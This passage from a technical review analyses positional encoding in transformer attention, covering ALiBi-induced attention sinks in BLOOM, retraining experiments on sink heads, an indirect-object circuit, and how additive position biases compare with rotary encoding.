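If every head gave the first token a lead of 7, then 100 tokens into a text that token would dominate attention in H9 to H15 but in none of the steeper heads, since H8 needs a lead of 7.5. This matches the reported band exactly, which is partly luck, because real leads vary between heads and BOS mass averages over many query positions. Still, the calculation shows that a band can arise even if all the heads favour the first token equally.

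The figures for H5 suggest that the content scores of steeper heads also favour the first token to some extent. Schallon reports a BOS mass between 0.166 and 0.666 for H5 in 18 layers of BLOOM-1.7B. With equal content scores, a head with H5's slope of 1/8 would have a BOS mass of 0.14 on a 20-token prompt, 0.06 on 50 tokens and 0.03 on 100. Unless the prompt was very short, all 18 heads favoured the first token in their content scores, and ALiBi's distance penalty kept most of them below the cutoff.

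The paper does not give the prompt's length, which matters a great deal here. H5 needs a lead only about 1.5 higher than H15 on 20 tokens, but 57 higher on 500 tokens. A longer prompt should therefore move the lower edge of the band towards gentler slopes. Gu, Pang and colleagues found that their similar measure of sinks tends to fall as inputs get longer, so they fixed the length at 64 tokens. The percentages for BLOOM are best read as a comparison between heads on one prompt.

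They also depend on the cutoff. Schallon describes BOS mass as bimodal, with most heads near 0 or above 0.8, so moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 would change almost nothing. But in the H5 column, that change would reclassify three of the four heads above 0.5.

H31 in the 32-head models does not fit the explanation. It has the gentlest slope in its layer, 1/256, so it can reach the first token most easily, yet it lies outside the reported band in both the 3B and the 7.1B model. H15 in the 16-head models has the same slope and lies inside the band. A gentle slope therefore allows a sink but does not guarantee one. Alternatively, H31 may narrowly miss whatever criterion defined the band. The paper's tables give no values for H31, but in the text the band extends to the maximum index, which contradicts the tables.

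### Why the first token attracts attention

These sinks must come from the content scores, because the position bias would give the first token the least weight if all content scores were equal.

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention maps of BLOOM and four other models on ordinary text and on a single repeated word, such as "the the the". BLOOM has a first-token sink on ordinary text, but on repeated words the sink disappears and only the decay with distance remains. The sink persists in GPT-2, whose position vectors still distinguish the first token. The proof about identical tokens predicts the result for BLOOM.

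Fu and colleagues conclude that methods such as ALiBi shape attention weights without adding position information to the hidden states that later layers read. Their conclusion holds for repeated words but not for ordinary text, where Song and Zhong found position information in BLOOM's residual stream. The attention sink is also a counterexample, because a head that consistently scores the first token highest must be able to recognise that token.

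BLOOM probably forms attention sinks without a special start token. A user on its Hugging Face discussion page, abuelnasr, pointed out that the tokenizer defines a start token but does not add it to the input. Schallon does not mention adding one, so the "beginning-of-sequence token" in that paper may have been just the first word of the prompt. Gu, Pang and colleagues measured sinks on inputs without a start token, so sinks do not need one.

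When the first token is an ordinary word, the model can recognise it as the first only after the first layer, where it attends only to itself. In LLaMA3-8B, a rotary model, Gu, Pang and colleagues found that the first token's vector is much longer than the others from about the second layer on. Its keys are unusually short, but they point in nearly the same direction as most queries, so their dot products are high. Its values are also short, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. Nobody has published the same measurements for BLOOM. They would be easy to compare with the slopes, because an ALiBi head's dot product excludes the position bias, while a rotary head's includes the effect of distance.

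These sinks are a case of position leakage, so a head in the band could have a large content term even if its attention doesn't depend on what the words mean.

ALiBi is unlikely to be the cause of the sinks, although Schallon calls them a pathology that it induces. Nearly all heads in the rotary models Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B are sinks too, by the somewhat looser measure of Gu, Pang and colleagues. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested whether rotary encoding causes sinks by giving the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. This did not substantially reduce the sinks in any of five models. ALiBi does seem to affect which heads become sinks, and its steep slopes probably keep some heads from becoming sinks.

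*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they let a model control how much information its tokens mix, and that larger models and models trained on longer texts should need more of them. In BLOOM, a head with a gentle slope would, without a sink, average over dozens or hundreds of tokens when none is relevant, so sinks would prevent the most mixing in the band's heads. This could explain the band as well as the heads' reach does.

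The paper found stronger sinks in the larger Llama 3.1 models, as its argument predicts. In BLOOM, the share instead falls from 44% in the smallest model to 31% in the 7.1B model. This is weak evidence against the argument, since the BLOOM models that Schallon tested have only 24 or 30 layers, while the Llama models have between 32 and 126. The cutoffs also differ (0.5 for BLOOM and 0.8 for Llama).

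### Repairing the heads

Schallon then tried to make the affected heads of BLOOM-1.7B useful by retraining them. The method replaces a head's query, key and value weights with random ones and sets its output weights to zero, so that at first the head adds nothing to the residual stream. Training then updates only these weights. Schallon retrained 108 heads among H9 to H15 in layers 5 to 22 in the first pass, and 39 others in the second. The training text was a small collection that Schallon had put together for another project, in sequences of 512 tokens.

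| | Original model | After first pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy heads, of 384 | 242 | 341 | 379 |
| Perplexity, training | 16.99 | 15.13 | 15.10 |
| Perplexity, 12 held-out prompts | 21.45 | 27.52 | 28.76 |

The number of healthy heads is limited evidence of what the heads have learned, because a head with random query and key weights would already count as healthy. Such a head has no systematic preference for the first token, so its BOS mass should be close to what its kernel gives, which is well under 0.5 on any prompt of reasonable length. In a further experiment that also reinitialised the H5 heads, their BOS mass ended between 0.021 and 0.079, about what their slope alone would produce on a prompt of 50 to 100 tokens. These low values are therefore compatible both with heads that respond to content and with heads that hardly do.

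The model's perplexity fell on its training material but rose on the held-out prompts, which include English, French and German sentences and program code. Schallon attributes the rise to specialisation and tested this by repeating the first pass on about 541,000 tokens of C4, a collection of ordinary web text. All 108 heads again counted as healthy by the third round of training. On 50 other C4 texts, this model had a perplexity of 29.30, compared with 32.42 for the original BLOOM and 74.11 for the model trained on the first collection. Like that earlier model, it did worse than the original on the 12 held-out prompts, with a perplexity of 29.59.

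The C4 control shows that heads leave the sink state with either training text. It cannot show that the revived heads improve the model, because any extra training on web text could lower perplexity on web text. Testing this would require a comparison with a model trained for as long on the same text without reinitialisation. Schallon trained affected heads this way and reports that none recovered in 15 rounds, but gives no perplexity for the resulting model.

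It is also unclear which text the "training" perplexity refers to. For the C4 model it rose from 20.80 to 36.31 or more as training continued. Schallon attributes this to overfitting, but overfitting normally lowers perplexity on the training text. The same uncertainty affects the paper's most striking result. The model from the experiment that included H5 briefly reached a training perplexity of 12.70, 25% below the original, before getting worse again. The experiment had one run, and the paper gives no held-out perplexity for it.

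The H5 experiment contains a useful ablation, although Schallon does not present it as one. The method sets the output weights of the 126 treated heads to zero, so the model starts training without the contribution of a third of its heads. Its perplexity at that point was 19.25, compared with 16.99 for the intact model. This 13% increase is modest for so many heads, which fits the view that most of them were doing little. It still shows that they contributed something, but not how much of that came from the 112 sinks and how much from the 14 healthy H5 heads.

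Reinitialising some heads also changed the behaviour of others. Of the about 200 heads in H0 to H8, which the first pass left alone, 76 changed their BOS mass by more than 0.05 when the model trained on the first collection, and 56 did when it trained on C4. Their weights and position biases stayed the same, so the change must have come through the residual stream and the content scores.

Schallon also followed the untreated heads in H9 to H15 through the C4 training and concluded that those with steeper slopes were more sensitive to such changes. That conclusion needs the same correction as the explanation of the band. The H15 heads have the gentlest slope and drifted most, with an average change in BOS mass of 0.154 by the end. But the H12 heads drifted least, at 0.019, and their slope is gentler than that of the H9 heads, which drifted by 0.051. With only two to four heads at each index,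 these figures do not establish a trend in either direction.

The paper suggests that the drift spreads between heads with the same index because they read the same slice of the projection that produces queries, keys and values. But each layer has its own projection, and each head can read from the whole residual stream. The only built-in connection between heads with the same index in different layers is their shared slope.

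### The indirect-object circuit in BLOOM-560M

Researchers have traced at least one complete circuit in a BLOOM model. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a multilingual model uses the same components for the same grammatical task in different languages. They used indirect object identification, the task that *Interpretability in the Wild* studied in GPT-2 small. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". BLOOM-560M preferred the right name in every English example and 95% of the Chinese ones.

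In the GPT-2 circuit, duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads first detect that "Susan" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here Susan) then stop later heads from attending to that name. Finally, name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Zhang and colleagues looked for these heads in BLOOM with two methods. The first, information flow routes, estimates how much each head contributes to the residual stream. They applied it to 50 examples in each language and counted how often each head's contribution exceeded a threshold. The English and Chinese counts correlated at 0.72. As a control, they compared the English task with an unrelated task, putting English verbs into the past tense, and those counts correlated at 0.48. The same heads therefore tend to matter in both languages, though some of them seem to matter for any task.

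The second method, path patching, tests cause and effect. The researchers ran the model on an original sentence and an altered one, then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If this changed the model's preference for "Mary", the head contributed to that preference. Working backwards from the output, they found nearly the same circuit in English and Chinese, with the same kinds of heads as in GPT-2.

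Zhang and colleagues also checked the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads by measuring their attention on random tokens. This standard kind of test identified previous-token and induction heads in BLOOM-560M, even though ALiBi favors the current token. The researchers do not consider how the previous-token heads overcome that bias. The heads' scores would help explain it, because no head in the model's first layer can put more than about 51% of its attention on the previous token on average. A higher score would have to come from a head in a later layer, using information that earlier heads had recorded.

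The study never mentions ALiBi, and its main method would not reveal what the bias does. Path patching compares two sentences of equal length but different words, so the distances between tokens, and therefore the position biases, are the same in both runs. Any difference must come from content scores or from the values that heads copy. For the later past-tense experiments, Zhang and colleagues switched from BLOOM to Qwen2-0.5B, which uses rotary position embeddings, but they switched because BLOOM did poorly in Chinese, not because of its position scheme.

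Even so, the bias favours the wrong name in this task. If each word in the example is one token, "Mary" is 10 tokens before the end and the second "Susan" only 4, so "Susan" gains an advantage of 6 times the head's slope. This is 4.2 in H0, 0.75 in H5 and 0.02 in H15. A name mover at H0 would need content scores that outweigh a substantial penalty, while at H15 the bias would be negligible. This suggests that BLOOM's name movers should have moderate or gentle slopes. Their slopes can be calculated from the paper's circuit diagram, which labels heads by layer and index, because in BLOOM-560M a head with index k, counting from 0, has slope 2^(−(k+1)/2). Zhang and colleagues do not make this comparison. It could at most rule out the steepest heads as natural candidates, since at such short distances most of the 16 slopes impose only a small penalty.

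The sinks complicate the example further. The first "Susan" is also the first token of the text unless a start token comes before it, so a head that always attends to the first token would seem to attend to the repeated name. Adding a few neutral words at the start of the sentence would separate the first token from the repeated name.

### What the separate bias could still reveal

Most studies of BLOOM have not used the fact that its position bias is additive. Zhang and colleagues traced their circuit with TransformerLens, whose current code for BLOOM builds the biases automatically, so an analyst need not know they exist. Schallon appeals to the slopes but reads them in the wrong order, and measures only the final attention weights, which already combine content and position. Fu and colleagues come closer to using the additivity, because with repeated words only the kernel shapes attention.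 Song and Zhong examined the query-key products of two BLOOM heads. Schröder and colleagues calculated from the slopes alone where each head's weights should underflow, then checked this against BLOOM-560M.

Separating the position bias from the content score would be most useful for studying the sinks. For every head in BLOOM-1.7B, an analyst could subtract the position bias from the logits and measure how far the first token's content score exceeds the average of the others. If steep heads have leads as large as those of gentle heads, the penalty alone keeps the steep heads from becoming sinks, and the band reflects how far back heads can attend. If their leads are small, they never learned to favour the first token, perhaps because a head confined to a few nearby tokens has little mixing to avoid. Running the same measurement on the 3B and 7.1B models would show whether H31 lacks this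 lead altogether or falls just short of the cutoff.

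## What does keeping position and content apart cost a model?

In an additive model, a token's content score is the same at every distance unless positional information has leaked into it. This makes the weights easier to read but restricts what one head can do. For example, no single additive head can attend to token A at 2 places back and token B at 5 places back without also attending to A at 5 or B at 2, whatever its weights and biases.

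### Why one head cannot pair tokens with distances

Take a fixed query, and let s_A, s_B and s_0 be the content scores of A, B and the current token. The log-odds of attending to each pairing rather than to the current token are

L(A, 2) = s_A − s_0 + b(2) − b(0)

L(B, 5) = s_B − s_0 + b(5) − b(0)

L(A, 5) = s_A − s_0 + b(5) − b(0)

L(B, 2) = s_B − s_0 + b(2) − b(0).

The two wanted pairings contain the same terms as the two unwanted ones, so

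L(A, 2) + L(B, 5) = L(A, 5) + L(B, 2).

If the head gives both wanted pairings more attention than it gives the current token, the left side is positive, so the right side must be positive too. At least one unwanted pairing therefore also gets more attention than the current token. The same holds for any other threshold.

Suppose a head needs to attend to token A two places back and token B five places back, but not to B two places back. In an ALiBi head with slope 1/2, if A leads the current token by 4 in content score and B leads it by 5.5, the position bias reduces both leads to 3 at the intended distances. But B two places back would lead by 4.5, so the head would attend to it even more. A rotary head can avoid this with only two of its dimensions. Rotary encoding rotates each pair of dimensions at its own rate, the fastest being 1 radian per token. Moving a key from 2 to 5 places back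 rotates that pair by 3 radians, almost half a circle, so a key that lines up with the query at one of these distances gets a negative score at the other. The key for A can line up with the query at distance 2, and the key for B at distance 5.

| Pairing | Log-odds, ALiBi head | Log-odds, one rotary pair |
|---|---|---|
| A at 2 (wanted) | 3 | 3 |
| B at 5 (wanted) | 3 | 3 |
| A at 5 (unwanted) | 1.5 | −3.0 |
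| B at 2 (unwanted) | 4.5 | −3.0 |

The rotary column assumes that the current token scores zero in these two dimensions. The rotary pair also has a drawback. At distance 8 it has turned almost a full circle further than at distance 2, so A would score 2.9 there. The head needs other, slower pairs to distinguish the two distances.

We can arrange a head's logits for one query in a table with a row for each token and a column for each distance. In an additive head, the rows differ only by an added constant, whereas in a rotary head with 64 dimensions, each row is a weighted sum of up to 64 functions of distance.

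Additive models can work around the limit. A single head can select one pairing of token and distance, so a T5 model could use two heads, one for A with a bias that peaks at distance 2 and one for B with a bias that peaks at distance 5. A first-layer ALiBi head can select A at distance 2 but not B at distance 5, because its bias always favours a nearer B. In later layers, the content score can depend on distance if earlier heads have recorded which tokens are nearby.

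### A task that needs both at once

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether additive schemes do badly when a task combines content and position. Their paper, *Unpacking Positional Encoding in Transformers*, is an early version of *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu and colleagues, ICLR 2026). They call a scheme additive if position enters the logit as separate terms in a sum, which covers ALiBi, the T5 bias and position vectors. In a multiplicative scheme, such as rotary encoding, a factor that depends on distance multiplies the products of query and key.

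In the main task, the model must determine how far apart two trigger words are in a sequence. In a control task, it must count the trigger words in a sequence, so position is irrelevant. The models had six layers of 16 heads and handled sequences of up to 128 tokens.

| Scheme | Distance task, accuracy | Counting task, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| MLA | 88.3% | 97.4% |
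| No position encoding | 3.5% | 77.7% |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), in which each head adds an ordinary, position-free dot product to a separate rotary dot product. Gu and colleagues give the other results only as curves. On the distance task, rotary encoding did best, followed by position vectors. ALiBi did poorly, and the T5-style bias did not generalise to the test set. ALiBi also did worst at counting.

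The distance task tests the pairing limit only indirectly. The limit concerns which keys a head can attend to, but here the model must also output the distance. An ALiBi head's weight on a trigger word falls with distance, so later layers could in principle recover the distance from that weight. The failures show that small additive models did not learn to do this from 70,000 training examples. The counting scores are also a reason for caution, because MLA beat the model without position encoding by 20 points on a task where position is useless. Other features of the design must therefore matter a great deal at this size.

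The head ablations described earlier come from the distance task. Gu and colleagues call the rotary model's reliance on one first-layer head the single-head deposit pattern. The pattern did not appear in the counting task. The pattern moved from the first layer to the second when they added position vectors to a rotary model's embeddings, and it disappeared with MLA.

Analysts of a rotary model should therefore check its early layers for a single head that does most of the computation relating words to distances. The scattered effects in the ALiBi and T5-style models are harder to interpret. Those models had learned little of the task, so removing a head could not lower their accuracy much, and we cannot tell from the results how an additive model that had solved the task would distribute this computation across its heads.

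Gu and colleagues also try to prove that the difference comes from the position scheme. For ALiBi, they construct pairs of training examples whose gradients cancel, so no head gains an early advantage on the task. The construction adds a vector that W_Q and W_K both map to zero. It would also work in a rotary model, because a zero vector stays zero when rotated. Their result for rotary encoding avoids the cancellation by assuming that the gradients align, so the proofs do not establish a difference between the two schemes.

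A head that handles most of the positional processing may not be a reusable module. When Gu and colleagues trained rotary models to output the sum of several distances, the models failed on sequences longer than those in training, even when their training accuracy was nearly perfect. The researchers interpret the pattern as a training bias in which one head learns the task early and leaves the others little to learn from.

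An additive bias hurts a model much less on ordinary text. *Context-aware Biases for Length Extrapolation* (Veisi, Amirzadeh and Mansourian, 2025) trained GPT-2-style models on 1,024-token sequences and measured perplexity at that length.

| Scheme | Educational web text, 334M parameters | Wikipedia, 44M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 16.79 | 22.74 |
| KERPLE | 16.70 | 22.56 |
| T5 bias | 17.26 | 23.60 |
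| Rotary encoding | 16.89 | 22.26 |

ALiBi was slightly better than rotary encoding on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, while the T5 bias was worse on both. The earlier comparisons by BigScience and by Schröder and colleagues show no consistent disadvantage to keeping position and content apart either. This may be because most text rarely requires a single head to pair particular tokens with particular distances, or because several heads and layers can do so together.

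### An encoder with separate streams

If separation harms a model so little, a designer could also keep position and meaning apart in the residual stream. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* does this in the six-layer encoder whose heads an earlier section described. Each token has two vectors, one with 720 dimensions for meaning and one with 48 for absolute position. These form two streams, each with its own queries, keys, values and normalisation. Each head computes one set of attention weights from both streams and the T5-style bias, then uses those weights to copy values within each stream. The streams exchange information directly only in the MLPs, and the model predicts masked words from the meaning stream alone.

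The paper compares this design with three encoders that also have six layers but use a single 720-dimensional stream. All four models were trained on about 22 billion tokens.

| Encoder | GLUE (language understanding) | MTEB (text embeddings) | SQuAD (question answering, F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position vectors | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| T5-style bias only | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Rotary encoding | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
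| Separate streams | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The separated encoder did about as well as the rotary one, although it has no term that multiplies content by distance. The encoder with only a T5-style bias fell behind on the first two benchmarks. On GLUE, it trailed the rotary encoder most in judging whether sentences are grammatical, scoring 0.36 against 0.48. The T5-style bias alone may give a small encoder too little information about position, since adding a position stream closed most of the gap, though the separated encoder also has about 6% more parameters.

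Keeping position separate from content made the position stream much easier to describe. Two directions account for 94% of the variance in its learned position vectors, compared with 23% in the encoder that adds position vectors to its embeddings. Tokens from the same sentence move closer together from layer to layer, and a linear probe predicted which sentence or line a token was in with an R² of 0.88 in the fifth layer. The R² in the same layer was 0.37 for the encoder with only a T5-style bias.

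But sentence boundaries come from punctuation and line breaks, which are content. Information about them reaches the position stream through the shared MLPs; when the researchers gave each stream its own MLP, the sentence groups did not form. Some positional information also reached the meaning stream, where a probe for absolute position had an R² of 0.44 in the first layer and 0.18 in the last. An analyst can tell exactly which stream contributed to a logit, but cannot assume that the position stream contains only positional information.

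The paper also reports that separating position from content improved the token representations, with the separated model scoring best on 42 of 65 linguistic tests. The comparison with the T5-style encoder is doubtful, because that encoder's scores match those of the encoder with position vectors to two decimals on all 65 tests. Two separately trained models would almost never match this closely, so one column of scores is probably a copy of the other. The comparison with the rotary encoders does not have this problem.

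### Biases that depend on the text

Other designers have gone in the opposite direction and made the additive bias depend on content. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, give each head a forget gate, a number f between 0 and 1 that the head computes from the vector at each token. The bias for a query at i and a key at j is the sum of the logarithms of the gates after the key, up to and including the query:

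D_ij = log f_(j+1) + … + log f_i.

If every gate equals e^(−m), this is ALiBi with slope m. Otherwise, two keys at the same distance can have very different biases. Suppose ordinary tokens have gates of 0.99 and a paragraph break has a gate of 0.01. A key 20 places back then has a bias of −0.2 if no break follows it and −4.8 if one does.

The logit is still a sum, and the softmax weight is still a product of a content factor and a bias factor. The bias factor no longer depends only on the head and the distance, so the head has no fixed positional kernel. An analyst can still recover a good deal:

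- On any given text, the analyst can record the gates and subtract D_ij from the logits to get the content scores.
- The bias difference between two keys is the sum of the log gates between them. As in ALiBi, it does not change as the query moves further on.
- In the first layer, a gate depends only on its own token. A table with one number per vocabulary entry therefore replaces the slope.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Group Representational Position Encoding* that ALiBi and the Forgetting Transformer are exact cases of one additive construction, while rotary encoding belongs to a separate family built from rotations. The Forgetting Transformer's gates also leave the pairing limit in place in the first layer. With the same tokens after it, B at 5 places back has all the gate penalties of B at 2 places back plus three more, so its logit cannot be higher.

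This limit did not prevent good predictions. In models with 360 million parameters and a context of 16,384 tokens, perplexity was 7.49 with rotary encoding, 7.25 with forget gates and 7.19 with both. In an improved version of the architecture, adding rotary encoding to the gates did not help (perplexity was 6.63 with it and 6.62 without it). Gates that respond to the text also did better than fixed ones, so part of what ALiBi gives up may be the ability to forget at different rates in different places. That ability does not require multiplying distance into the dot product.

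CABLE, the method Veisi and colleagues propose, also adds up a learned amount for each token between key and query, but then multiplies the total by a number computed from the query. The difference in bias between two keys therefore varies with the query, even when the tokens between them stay the same, though an analyst can still compute it from the activations. In the comparison above, CABLE's perplexities were 16.52 and 22.32, better than ALiBi's on both datasets.

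Data-adaptive encoding breaks the factorisation at an earlier step. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *DAPE*, pass the content scores and position biases of all the heads in a layer through a small neural network f and add its output to the logit:

logit = content score + position bias + f(content scores, position biases).

The last term depends on content and distance together, so exponentiating the logit no longer gives separate factors for content and distance. Because f can raise a score at one distance and lower it at another, a single head can also avoid the pairing limit. In experiments with 125-million-parameter models, this method had lower perplexity than ALiBi, KERPLE and rotary encoding, both at the training length and beyond it.

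The network treats each query-key pair separately, so other tokens can still affect the log-odds between two keys only through the query and key vectors. For a layer with 12 heads, f has only 24 inputs. An analyst can hold a pair's content scores fixed, vary the distance, and plot how the correction changes. In the first layer, this gives a separate token table for each distance, as in a rotary model.

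### What carries over to rotary models

Most leading models use rotary encoding, so a finding about ALiBi or T5 is more useful if it also applies to rotary models. Whether it does depends on its cause. Attention sinks and the leak of position from the first token come from softmax and the causal mask, which rotary decoders also use, and researchers have observed both effects in rotary models. The band of sinks at particular head indices in BLOOM depends on BLOOM's ALiBi slopes, which rotary models don't have. ALiBi's difficulty in building a previous-token head does not carry over either, since a rotary head can select distance 1 directly.

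The additive description can still be a useful approximation for some rotary heads. *LLM Biases* (2026) explains why it cannot be exact in general: each pair of dimensions contributes a wave whose size and starting angle depend on the content of the query and key, so no separate position factor comes out. Averaging over content does give one, however. Let m_Q and m_K be a head's average query and key before rotation, and let q̃ and k̃ be what remains of a particular query and key. Then

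√d × logit = m_Qᵀ R m_K + m_Qᵀ R k̃ + q̃ᵀ R m_K + q̃ᵀ R k̃.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives the first term as the average score at each distance when the tokens are independent. This term depends only on the head and the distance, so it acts as a position bias, but unlike a T5 bias, it has to be estimated from data. The other three terms still contain the rotation R. In an ALiBi head, none of them would contain R, and the third would cancel in the softmax.

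*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studies heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that attend at fixed distances, which produces diagonal stripes in their attention maps. Their queries and keys vary so little between tokens that the attention logit depends almost entirely on distance. A positional kernel would describe such a head well, though its bias would be a sum of waves rather than a straight line.

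At the other extreme, a rotary head can store content in pairs of dimensions that barely turn. In a head with 128 dimensions and the original rotary settings, the slowest pair turns by less than 7 degrees over 1,000 tokens. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a small model trained with rotary encoding stores position-independent features in the slow pairs. Over moderate distances, the scores from those pairs behave much like an ALiBi content score. Wu and colleagues show that the slow pairs can also make scores decay gradually with distance, which makes the resemblance closer, but rotary attention as a whole need not decay.

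*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) sorts heads between these extremes without running the model. It splits the rotary logit into the score the two vectors would have at distance 0 and a correction for the actual distance, then compares the sizes of the matrices that produce these two terms. If the correction is zero at every distance in the tested range, the head's logits do not depend on distance for any input. A large correction shows only that the head could use position, and the measure does not separate a pure distance preference from a mixture of distance and content.

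An analyst could make that distinction by estimating each rotary head's effective bias from text and measuring how much of the variation in logits with distance the bias explains. If it explains nearly all of the variation, the methods for T5 heads should work with little change. The head may be pairing particular tokens with particular distances if the bias explains little, and an analyst could not have learned how a single head does that by studying ALiBi or T5. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) gives another reason to check each position scheme separately. Across seven models with three schemes, the link between a statistic of a head's weights and its previous-token score varied with the scheme, even among models with heads of the same size.
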